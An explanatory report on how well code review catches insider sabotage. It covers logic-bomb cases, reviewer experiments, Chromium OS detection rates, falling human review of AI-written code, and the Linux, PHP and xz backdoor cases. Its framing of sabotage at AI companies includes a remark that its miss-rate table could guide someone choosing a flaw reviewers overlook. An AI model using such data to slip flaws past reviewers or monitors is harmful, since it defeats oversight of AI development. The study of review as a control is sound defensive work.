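In *Spotlight On*, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008) found that only 15 of the more than 200 insiders in CERT's database had used programming techniques. Code review is most relevant to these cases. Ten of the 15 insiders wanted revenge and four wanted money. Two were employed as programmers, five were system administrators, and the rest included managers, consultants, students and a salesman. A company that reviews only its developers' code would miss many attacks like these.

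Ten were also current employees when they acted, a higher share than in the 2005 study. Six used logic bombs, code that does its damage when a set date or event arrives. An employee can plant one while still trusted and leave before it goes off, so closing accounts promptly when people leave doesn't prevent the damage. One programmer added two lines of code to his employer's main product that began inserting stray letters into customers' data five months after he resigned. He had submitted the change from his boss's computer under his boss's username, so anyone who looked up the author would have suspected his boss.

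Cappelli and colleagues seldom explain how the victims traced the culprit, but in most of their summaries the attack had already succeeded. An IT manager at a state agency disabled one line of code that alerted the security office to certain transactions, then committed fraud for more than two years. In a rare case of early discovery, an administrator who feared being laid off set a logic bomb to wipe more than 70 servers on his birthday. A programming error stopped it, so he fixed the error and reset the bomb for his next birthday. A colleague found it a few months before that date while investigating a system error that seemed unrelated. The code had been in place for more than a year by then, and no planned inspection had found it.

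The researchers judged that in all 15 cases the organisation might have detected the change before it took effect if it had had controls to catch unauthorised modifications. Some organisations logged changes to important software, but either the tools allowed a release without a second person's approval or nobody checked the logs. This is a reason to require review, but the researchers made their judgement in hindsight, and a malicious line is easier to spot when you already know what it did. Also, no insider in these cases had to get code past an alert reviewer.

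CERT also recommends watching for behaviour that suggests a grievance. Nine of the 15 insiders were disgruntled, and nine had behaved in ways that caused concern. However, the study has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom also resent a small bonus or a missed promotion. If 60% of saboteurs and 10% of honest staff were visibly disgruntled, and 1 employee in 1,000 were a saboteur, investigating everyone who seemed disgruntled would give about 167 false alarms for each saboteur found. The 10% is invented, but the real figure would have to be far lower for disgruntlement to be a useful test on its own.

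### Only discovered sabotage is on the record

All these cases became known because someone noticed the damage or the change. Keeney and colleagues found theirs in news reports, court databases and the Secret Service's own investigations, and they warn that other cases may be different. Organisations may not report an insider because the damage is too small to prosecute, the evidence is weak or they fear bad publicity. The study also cites a 2004 survey of 500 security and law enforcement executives, in which only 70% could say whether insiders or outsiders had committed the electronic crimes they had experienced.

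ByteDance had dismissed the intern and informed his university two months before the rumours forced it to comment. Without them, the company might have settled the matter privately. Outsiders can look for past cases in open-source projects, where the history of changes is public, but not inside companies, which may have missed cases or kept them quiet.

This selection distorts the picture of what saboteurs do. In an invented example, 50 acts of sabotage are loud, such as wiping servers, and 50 are quiet, such as slightly weakening a model's safety training. If 80% of the loud acts become known but only 5% of the quiet ones, the record will contain 40 loud cases and two or three quiet ones. Someone who studied only the record would conclude that 94% of sabotage is loud. It is fairly certain that the real record also underrepresents quiet sabotage, because a backdoor or a secret loyalty works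 only while nobody notices it.

Known cases probably also give a distorted picture of who saboteurs are. People who want revenge often want their victim to notice. One contractor in CERT's study programmed his logic bomb to show his supervisor an insulting message before it deleted the organisation's files. A spy would avoid drawing attention like this. Revenge may therefore be less common among all saboteurs than among known ones, and undiscovered saboteurs may be more careful than a man who put his initials in his kill switch.

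When a code reviewer rejects a planted flaw as an apparent mistake, the author corrects it and nobody records an attempt at sabotage. The known cases are therefore mostly changes that reviewers missed or never saw, and they would look much the same whether review stopped a tenth of all sabotage or nine-tenths.

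## How often code reviewers find accidental security flaws

Honest mistakes are easier to study than sabotage because programmers make them all the time, and a researcher can put a typical one into code and count how many reviewers notice it. In two such experiments, between 3% and 81% of reviewers found a given flaw, depending mainly on the type of flaw and whether anyone had told the reviewers to look for security problems. The researchers modelled the flaws on common mistakes and did not disguise them, so the results show how reviewers deal with accidental flaws.

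### Experiments with known flaws

In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

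Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist. Some reviewers may therefore seem more skilled partly because they are more willing to raise concerns. A company that rewards reviewers for the number of flaws they find should expect more false alarms too.

Most reviewers at work look for other problems besides security flaws. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested 146 people, mostly software developers, without telling them that the study was about security. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Eighty of them received a version that pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection. The other version let an employee buy a negative number of extra days off, which would leave the company owing the employee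 money. Both flaws occur because the program doesn't check what the user has entered, and both are easy to fix.

Of the 80 reviewers who could have spotted the SQL injection, 52 did (65%), but only 14 of the other 66 noticed the negative number (21%). Many who found the SQL injection said it was a common flaw they had met before. Textbooks describe it with a standard example of an attack, but to notice the negative number, a reviewer has to work out for themselves what would happen if someone bought minus five days of holiday.

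The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection to find it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. In total, 60 of the 146 reviewers (41%) never found the flaw. Some mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had added this bug to check whether participants were making an effort, and 76 people found it. The researchers found no evidence that those 76 were more likely than the others to find the vulnerability, so a reviewer who is good at catching ordinary bugs may still be poor at catching security flaws.

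*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) compared different review instructions in a follow-up experiment with 150 developers. The 160-line code change let users register for a website and contained two flaws. If the database failed, the program wrote the user's email address and password data to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers gave 33 developers no special instructions and told 41 to look for security problems. Another 35 got the same instruction plus a 22-item security checklist, and the last 41 got it plus a seven-item checklist tailored to this code.

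Among the reviewers without special instructions, one noticed the log file and seven noticed MD5. The other three groups did far better.

| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number of holidays (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password data in a log file (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 54 of 117 (46%) |
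| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 73 of 117 (62%) |

In the last column, the 2021 figure combines the same people's first and second attempts, while the 2022 figure comes from different people. Braz and colleagues say that the instructions made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Reviewers found 12% of the flaws without instructions and 54% with them, about four and a half times as many.

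The basic instruction didn't mention log files or MD5, so the improvement came from thinking about security at all, not from knowing which flaw to look for. Both checklists included items relevant to the two flaws, but they didn't clearly work better than the instruction alone. In each of the three instructed groups, 46% of reviewers found the log file flaw. The MD5 flaw was found by 61% of reviewers with the instruction alone, 57% with the long checklist and 68% with the tailored one. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the checklists, but not one as large as the effect of the instruction.

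Reviewers' prior knowledge did matter. The one person who noticed the log file without being prompted worked at a bank that regularly emails its staff about sensitive data in logs. Most reviewers who spotted MD5 said they already knew it was unsafe, while ten of the uninstructed reviewers who missed it blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Instructions seem to help people use what they already know, which fits the 2021 results. The warning helped reviewers find nearly half of the missed SQL injections, which most programmers have heard of, but only 13% of the missed negative numbers.

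Some reviewers also assume that security is someone else's job. Three of the uninstructed participants in 2022 said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one expected a separate security assessment. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes another experiment, in which 124 freelance developers paid intermittent attention to security while reviewing code. A company can easily tell reviewers to look for security flaws, but reviewers who see the same reminder above every change may soon stop noticing it. These experiments covered a single sitting, so they did not test for this.

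Real reviewers could do worse than the participants did. Both teams excluded people who didn't seem to take the task seriously, judging this partly by whether they left any comments. At work, many reviewers approve changes without comment, and those approvals still count. The code in the experiments was also short and contained everything a reviewer needed to spot the flaw. On the other hand, participants weren't protecting a product they cared about, and the reward was a $5 donation to charity. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that higher stakes might make people more attentive.

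Every change in the two experiments contained a flaw, so neither experiment measured how often reviewers would object to a clean change. A company would need that rate to calculate the number of false alarms per detection.

### Catches and misses in real projects

Older research found that code reviewers' comments mostly make code easier to read and maintain, and that a minority lead to a bug fix. According to a study that Braz and colleagues cite, only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concern possible security flaws.

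Bosu and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, searched 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. The study covered flaws that code review can discover, so it left out vulnerable changes that no reviewer questioned and doesn't measure how often programmers introduce vulnerabilities. A low number could mean that flaws are rare or that reviewers seldom notice them.

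Changes by less experienced contributors were between 1.8 and 24 times more likely to be vulnerable, although experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes, presumably because they wrote most of the code. Larger changes were also more likely to be vulnerable. Bosu and colleagues suggest that security experts use such findings to choose which changes to examine. This makes sense for accidental flaws, but it would direct them towards large changes by newcomers and away from a small change by a trusted senior engineer, who may be better placed to commit sabotage.

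In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared reviews that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one. They studied Chromium OS, the open-source basis of Google's laptop operating system, where every change needs approval from other developers. They searched the comments in 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 words such as "overflow" and "exploit", then read the promising ones and confirmed 516 reviews in which someone had pointed out a real vulnerability. To find the misses, they traced security bugs that the project had later fixed back through the code's history and identified 374 reviews that had approved a vulnerable change.

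The counts of 516 caught flaws out of 890 do not give a reliable catch rate of 58%, because the researchers found the catches and the misses by different methods, each of which overlooks an unknown number of cases. They would not have counted a catch if the reviewer wrote "this looks wrong" without using any of the 105 words, and the misses leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered, which matter most. The design is useful for comparing types of flaw, and the differences between them are large.

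| Type of flaw in Chromium OS | Caught in review | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at once | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Incorrect calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Data or resources exposed to the wrong users or programs | 15 | 35 | 30% |
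| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 0% |

Reviewers did well when the problem was visible in a few lines, but badly when finding it required running the code or understanding a much larger part of the system. For example, a call to a dangerous function is wrong wherever it appears, but a reviewer can notice a missing permission check only if they know the program should check permissions at that point.

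The search method probably exaggerates the contrast. The 105 search words included the names of several dangerous functions, which made comments about those functions easy to find. But the list also included "permission", "privilege" and "authenticate", and the researchers still found only eight cases where reviewers caught faulty access control, against 58 where they missed it. The result for unchecked input also agrees with the holiday experiment, where most reviewers overlooked the negative number. Someone who wanted to plant a flaw could use a table like this to choose a type that reviewers usually miss.

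The same data give a rough idea of how often reviewers raise false alarms. After Paul and colleagues discarded comments that clearly had nothing to do with security, 1,337 were left, about one for every 300 reviews. Even if all of these had been mistaken, the false-positive rate would have been low. The search missed some concerns, but reviewers evidently raise few false alarms about security, partly because they seldom comment on it.

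Reviewers could make these comments without accusing anyone. To confirm a catch, the researchers looked for signs such as the code's author replying "Good catch" or "Oops!", or making the correction. Because reviewers and authors could treat the flaws as mistakes, these catches are weak evidence of how often review would expose a saboteur.

### Why reviewers miss flaws

Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the reviews that caught a flaw from those that missed one. Its AUROC was 0.91, but it would need testing on other projects before a company relied on it. The most informative feature was the number of directories (folders of code) that a change affected. The more directories, the more likely reviewers were to miss the flaw. They were also more likely to miss flaws in files that developers had changed many times before.

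Reviewers did better on changes that were meant to fix a bug, perhaps because knowing about a bug made them more careful. They also did better when the review took longer and when they had often reviewed the same file. The finding about file experience is encouraging for companies that assign each part of the code to people who know it well. Reviewers were also more likely to catch flaws when they had often worked with the code's author, but that finding may not carry over to sabotage. Familiarity with a colleague's style helps a reviewer notice a mistake, but it could also make the reviewer less suspicious of that colleague.

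More surprisingly, developers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss a vulnerability. This may be because the most experienced reviewers get the most requests, and so have less time for each, or because they get the most difficult changes. Experience itself is unlikely to make people worse at reading code. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw, but each participant had only one change to read and no others waiting.

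The number of reviewers made no significant difference in the Chromium OS model. If reviewers' errors were independent, three people who each had a 21% chance of noticing the negative number of holidays would have about a 51% chance of catching it between them. But reviewers may share blind spots, or each may rely on the others to look carefully. Teams may also assign more reviewers to harder changes, which would hide the benefit of extra reviewers. Requiring two people to approve each change prevents one person from acting alone, but it may not double the scrutiny.

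Research on whether more review leads to safer software is divided. Braz and colleagues cite several studies, including one that covered over 3,000 open-source projects, in which more reviews and more reviewers were associated with better security. They also cite a study of Chromium that contradicts these findings. The effect of review is hard to isolate because projects that take it seriously usually take other precautions too.

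*Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the programming language PHP. Reviewers raised security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. This suggests that reviewers can sometimes notice almost any kind of flaw, but they could still miss most flaws of a particular kind.

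Companies can automate part of code review with static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. These tools can check every change, and they are best suited to flaws with a recognisable form, such as dangerous functions. But Chromium OS reviewers already caught all 53 of the recorded dangerous functions, so for that type of flaw a tool would mainly save them time. Tools have more difficulty detecting a missing permission check unless someone has specified who should have permission. Braz and colleagues also cite research in which developers found these tools confusing and rarely adopted them.

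### AI-written code and the time left to review it

Most of this evidence concerns people reading code that other people wrote, but several AI companies now say that AI writes most of their new code. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that OpenAI and Google say AI writes 75% or more of their new code. These figures come from the companies themselves and don't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

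The best evidence on how this affects review comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the number had nearly doubled, and the company was labelling about 90% of changes as written by AI.

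The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer about doubled. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

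The human reviews that remained were also less thorough. The share of changes that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems that reviewers could read only so many changes carefully and approved the extra ones without comment.

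A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to criticise. AI-written changes also attracted about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers were checking AI-written code, but they had too much of it to review.

If people caught half of the flaws in the changes they review, a fall in coverage from 89% to 68% would by itself reduce the share of all flaws they catch from about 45% to 34%. To make up for this, the AI reviewers would have to catch about 23% of the flaws in the changes they cover, assuming that flaws are spread evenly and that people and AI tools miss them independently. That may be easy for common mistakes, but it would be harder for flaws that depend on what the system is meant to do, and harder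 still if the tools overlook the same flaws as people.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a company reverses a change when something goes visibly wrong, and a security flaw can stay in a product for years without causing trouble. These measures would probably not detect a rise in vulnerabilities, and would be even less likely to detect sabotage whose author took care to keep everything working.

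This was also a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, but open-source AI projects show a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues examined merged changes from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Among changes with no trace of AI use, the share that a person reviewed held steady at about 80%. But human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their earlier level on those changes and to 36% on changes with signs of AI use.

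Part of this decline may be harmless. Reviewers have less reason to comment on spelling and layout when AI tools produce tidy code or an AI reviewer has already commented on those issues. Reviewers may be writing more comments in total than in 2024, but they are spreading them over much more code. Human review was least common for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, although the drop was smaller in projects that were active throughout.

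Statements by AI company staff suggest that some of them have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite a post in which Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, places Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where, as they interpret it, development is automated and people step in only for exceptions. This fits poorly with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to which people review code before it enters the shared codebases. Both accounts could be accurate if practice has changed since the report, or if reviews still happen but have become brief. Anthropic has predicted that human review will slow AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

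A saboteur on the staff could hide a planted flaw more easily among three times as many changes. The saboteur could also blame the AI agent that wrote the change, which makes intent even harder to prove than when the engineer typed the code. Companies may be able to recover some evidence from logs of what the engineer asked the agent to do, if they keep them.

### How good are AI reviewers?

AI reviewers could in principle restore much of the scrutiny that companies have lost. A model can read every change equally thoroughly at any hour, and it has been trained on more examples of vulnerabilities than any engineer has seen. Its prompt can tell it to consider security in every review. It can also compare every change with its stated purpose, as Anthropic's reviewer does.

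He and colleagues show how widely one company used such tools, but not how many flaws the tools caught or how often they raised false alarms. The researchers say that evaluation of automated reviewers is only beginning. A company can obtain these figures for its own tools as the experimenters did, by inserting known flaws into some changes and leaving others clean. It would need both kinds, since an AI reviewer that comments on everything would have perfect sensitivity but be useless.

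Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, examined 4,022 changes by AI coding agents for signs of poor security, combining their own reading with an AI judge whose accuracy they had checked. They found at least one sign in 38.9% of the changes. Most of these concerned supply-chain integrity, meaning how a project obtains and verifies the software it depends on. A sign of poor practice is not necessarily a flaw that an attacker could use.

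The study's most telling result concerns leaked credentials, such as a password or access key left in the code. Existing human and automated reviews missed 81.1% of the genuine leaks before the change was merged, so their combined sensitivity was about 19%. A plain-text credential is visible within a single line, so the evidence from Chromium OS suggests it should be among the easier flaws to catch. The projects may have had weak review processes or almost none, so AI companies could do better. But the result shows that even simple flaws can get through when automated review is added.

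Although these changes involved an AI agent, people introduced 67.6% of the leaked credentials. Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may become less vigilant when they work with an agent. Bodkin and colleagues cite related randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code. If that effect is general, companies will find it harder to train reviewers who can catch what an AI tool misses.

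An AI reviewer could also share the weaknesses of the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both are versions of the same model. A company can reduce this risk by using a different model to review, or by reserving human reviewers for flaws that tools handle badly. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of which code people no longer read. A saboteur could use this information, so the company would have to restrict access to it and check some of the exempt changes at random.

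Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which would check the people instead of the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question those responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understood an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. The audits would expose teams that approve code they haven't read. A saboteur who understood their own change could pass, but they would have to explain it convincingly to an auditor who had just studied it.

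### Other reasons to keep reviewing code

Code review can be worth doing even if it misses most vulnerabilities. The 516 that reviewers caught in Chromium OS were real flaws, and developers removed them before they entered the codebase, when flaws are easiest to fix. For a company worried about sabotage, review also has three benefits that detection rates don't measure.

Code review spreads knowledge among developers. Braz and colleagues note that earlier researchers identified this as one of the main results of review, and they suggest that experienced developers use it to teach junior colleagues to recognise vulnerabilities. A second person who understands a piece of code may also notice if something goes wrong with it. If only one engineer has read the software that grades a model during training, nobody else is in a position to notice that it has started grading wrongly.

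Review may also deter sabotage. An engineer who knows that a colleague will read a change may worry about being asked about it, and so give up or choose a slower, less damaging method. The experiments don't measure this, because no participant was deciding whether to plant a flaw. Deterrence presumably depends on how thorough people believe the reviewers are. If reviewers at a company approve half of all changes without comment, engineers there will know it from their own work, and a saboteur among them would have little to fear. Accountability may also make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more thoroughly.

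Code review also leaves a record of who wrote a change, who approved it and what they said about it. Because Chromium OS had kept these records, Paul and colleagues could trace 239 security bugs back to the reviews that had missed them, in some cases years later. An investigator who finds one planted flaw could use similar records to list everything else its author submitted, unless the author used a colleague's login.

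## Deliberate flaws in Linux, PHP and xz Utils

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose a change, so outsiders can often reconstruct what happened when someone plants a flaw. Four well-documented cases involve Linux (twice), the programming language PHP, and xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. Reviewers rejected flawed changes to Linux in 2020 and spotted a malicious change to PHP in 2021, a couple of hours after it entered the code. The other two cases were first detected by means other than review. A mismatch between two copies of the code exposed an earlier attack on Linux, and an engineer found the xz backdoor after wondering why logins had become half a second slower.

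### A missing approval record in Linux, 2003

In 2003, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept the master copy of its code in a system called BitKeeper. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so the project also kept a second copy, called a mirror, in a different system. According to Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, every change carried a pointer to the record of its approval. On 5 November, Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed a change in the mirror that had no pointer. Nobody had approved it, and it was not in the master copy. Someone had apparently broken into the mirror's server and added two lines of code that would let a program take complete control of the computer.

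Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003) says the scripts that copied changes to the mirror detected the discrepancy. It advised anyone who had copied the mirror since the previous day to copy it again, so the code was probably exposed for about a day. The mirror's records falsely listed David Miller, a long-standing kernel developer, as the author.

Developers worked out what the lines did only after the missing record drew their attention to them. According to Jones, in *Thwarted Linux backdoor*, McVoy was at first annoyed that someone had not logged the change properly. When other developers looked at the code, one called it odd and another asked whether it was a backdoor. McVoy (2003) replied, "Good eyes, I missed that," in *BK2CVS problem*. The developers worked out what the code did that same day, but they already knew that the change had no approval, which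 is a much stronger hint than a general reminder to think about security.

The code also gave some evidence of intent. The altered function makes one program wait for another, and InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) argues that such a function had no reason to change a user's privileges. One reader of the Princeton account suggested that an exhausted developer might have taken a shortcut around the approval process. Another replied that an honest developer would have admitted it. Nobody has publicly identified who made the change.

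The comparison worked because the attacker had changed only one copy. CNCF's *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, rates the impact as low for the same reason. If a reviewer had approved the change for the master copy, the scripts would have copied it to the mirror and the two would have matched. Comparing copies can therefore find changes that bypassed review, but it can't find bad changes that reviewers approved.

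Unexplained differences can also make honest people look suspicious. In 2025, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, noticed strange alterations to the history of changes that Kees Cook, a trusted kernel developer, had submitted. Cook temporarily lost access to his kernel.org account. *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions* (Corbet, 2025) reports that the cause was an accident with Git, the system developers now use to track changes.

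### The University of Minnesota's experiment

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel developers would accept patches (proposed changes) that deliberately introduced vulnerabilities. If a maintainer (someone who decides which patches to accept) approved a flawed patch, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw before anyone merged it and supply a correct version. Released versions of Linux should therefore have stayed safe whether or not reviewers noticed the flaws, so judging the review process requires knowing what the maintainers decided and why.

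The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, published the findings of its investigation on 5 May 2021. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021), a message by a board member, quotes the board's timeline, which lists five patches sent under false identities between 4 and 21 August 2020. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts only the four sent from 9 August onwards as part of the experiment, and describes one of them as valid.

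LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reconciles the two counts. One of the five patches was an ordinary fix, and another was meant to be flawed but was accidentally valid. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of these, although apparently not always because they had noticed the bug. A maintainer who rejects a flawed patch as unnecessary has not detected the flaw, and might accept a more useful patch with the same flaw.

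Three patches are also too few to estimate a detection rate. Reviewers who stopped only 37% of such patches would stop three in a row about one time in twenty. The researchers were studying code that uses a resource after releasing it, a type of memory error that Chromium OS reviewers nearly always missed. The Linux result is encouraging, but it doesn't outweigh the evidence from Chromium OS.

### Honest mistakes that looked like sabotage

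The ban came eight months later, in response to different patches. On 6 April 2021, Aditya Pakki of the same university posted a buggy patch. According to LWN, one developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after that. On 20 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, accused the Minnesota researchers of once again experimenting on reviewers. He then banned the entire university from contributing.

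His suspicion was understandable but wrong. The patch came from an experimental tool that searches code for bugs, and by 22 April the advisory board had said the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. The university later said the five patches sent on 6 April were unnecessary and of poor quality, but made in good faith.

By then, kernel developers had begun to re-examine the university's earlier contributions. The work took more than 80 people, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. According to the board's figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 of the 435 accepted changes were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and later work had already repaired another 25. The university maintains that none of these changes was part of the experiment, and Cook described the faults as unintentional.

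The search therefore found no sabotage, but it did find 39 faults that the original reviewers had accepted. Another 25 had already been repaired, so reviewers had let through 64 honest errors in all, although they had kept out three planted bugs. About 15% of the group's accepted changes had contained a mistake.

After one proven deception, developers found it hard to believe that other poor work from the same university was not deliberate. As late as 29 April, Kroah-Hartman described the university's changes as submitted in "bad faith". Another developer, Pavel Machek, later asked whether the kernel developers owed the university an apology. Cook conceded that the wording should have distinguished malicious changes from valid fixes, but he defended the re-examination as due diligence. A company that has caught one saboteur could easily become just as suspicious of the rest of that person's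 team.

### Testing reviewers without their consent

The researchers experimented on the reviewers without their consent. Wheeler (2021) objected to this in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, adding that the researchers had consulted their university's ethics board only afterwards. Linux's advisory board concluded that they had broken several documented rules, including by submitting patches under false identities, according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*. The university suspended the research on 21 April, the day its computer science department's leaders learned the details, according to its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

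In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), readers argued over the ethics of the patches. One thought that comparisons with unethical medical experiments trivialised the medical cases. He said the patches had only wasted some time, and that employers routinely send staff fake phishing emails without asking each person first. He added that a spy could have sent the same patches and would not have published a paper about them afterwards.

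Four researchers had complained to the conference that was due to publish the paper. One of them replied that wasting people's time is itself a harm. He argued that research on people needs informed consent or, in rare cases where consent would defeat an important purpose, close oversight by an independent committee. Another reader said that the board's report described a reviewer who had spent time mentoring the supposed newcomer. The deception had exploited the willingness to help that volunteer projects rely on.

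The experiment lacked the approval and consent that phishing tests usually have. As one reader replied, a senior manager has normally approved such a test, and employees have usually accepted the monitoring as a condition of their job. The Minnesota researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission while keeping the timing secret from individual reviewers. Each reviewer still would not have consented, but someone responsible for the project could have limited the disruption and made sure that no flawed patch was merged.

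An AI company can do better by telling its reviewers in advance that some changes will contain planted flaws. The warning could make them more careful than usual, since in experiments by Braz and colleagues, simply asking reviewers to consider security greatly increased detection. This would be a problem for a one-off study measuring ordinary vigilance, but it would matter less to a company that ran such tests all year, because the extra care would be part of its normal review.

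### Malicious changes to PHP, 2021

On 28 March 2021, two malicious changes appeared on the server that held PHP's source code. They would have let an attacker run commands on any website that used the altered version. The records falsely attributed them to Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's founder, and Nikita Popov, one of its maintainers. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) points out that Git accepts any name and email address as the author of a change.

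Reviewers caught this attack. DevStyler quotes Popov as saying that "routine post-commit code review" found the first change a couple of hours later and that it was "rather obviously malicious". Michael Voříšek was the first developer to point it out. The project removed both changes before they reached production, according to TechSpot (2021).

This is the clearest success for code review in the four cases, but the flaw was conspicuous. The reviewers also read the change after it had entered the shared code, and caught it in time only because PHP had not yet released it. At a company that deploys changes within minutes, they would have been too late. In the discussion that followed, one PHP developer recalled that changes to the project's website had once gone live automatically, and asked someone to check whether they still did.

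The investigators found the malicious code almost at once, but they had to revise their explanation of how the attacker got in twice. Popov removed the first change and withdrew Lerdorf's access, but about twelve hours later the attacker made the second change under Popov's name. Popov then suspected that someone had taken over the server. Access logs eventually showed that the attacker had logged in with valid passwords, possibly from a leaked database.

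Nikita Popov (2021) announced that PHP would move its main code repository to GitHub, where members would need two-factor authentication to log in. Other developers proposed requiring a digital signature on every change, so that using a false name would no longer be enough to get a change in. Three years later, in *Requiring GPG Commit Signing*, Rethans (2024) asked colleagues whether to introduce this requirement, and one replied that he thought it already existed.

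### The xz backdoor, 2024

The person who planted the xz backdoor used the name Jia Tan and had spent about two years earning the maintainers' trust. By 2024, Jia Tan could publish official releases. Liguori (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that Jia Tan clearly had the project's signing key, which users rely on to confirm that a release is genuine. A signature check would have passed, because it confirms who approved a release but not whether that person is honest.

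Two releases contained the malicious code, one in late February and one on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). Andres Freund, a database developer, exposed it on 29 March. Over several weeks, he had noticed that SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer, was using too much processor time on a test version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux. A tool that checks how programs use memory was also reporting errors.

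In his original post, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected a problem in Debian's own package, but traced the delay to xz. The backdoor interfered with the way SSH checks a user's identity. Freund had not finished analysing it but thought it probably allowed an attacker to get in or to run commands.

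Someone reading the source code was unlikely to notice the backdoor. Part of it was only in the packages that the project released, not in the public repository where developers normally read the code. The rest was in the repository, but not in a form that a person could read. SSH doesn't use xz directly, but Debian and several other distributors had modified SSH so that it loaded part of xz. Even a careful reviewer of SSH would therefore have had no particular reason to examine a compression tool.

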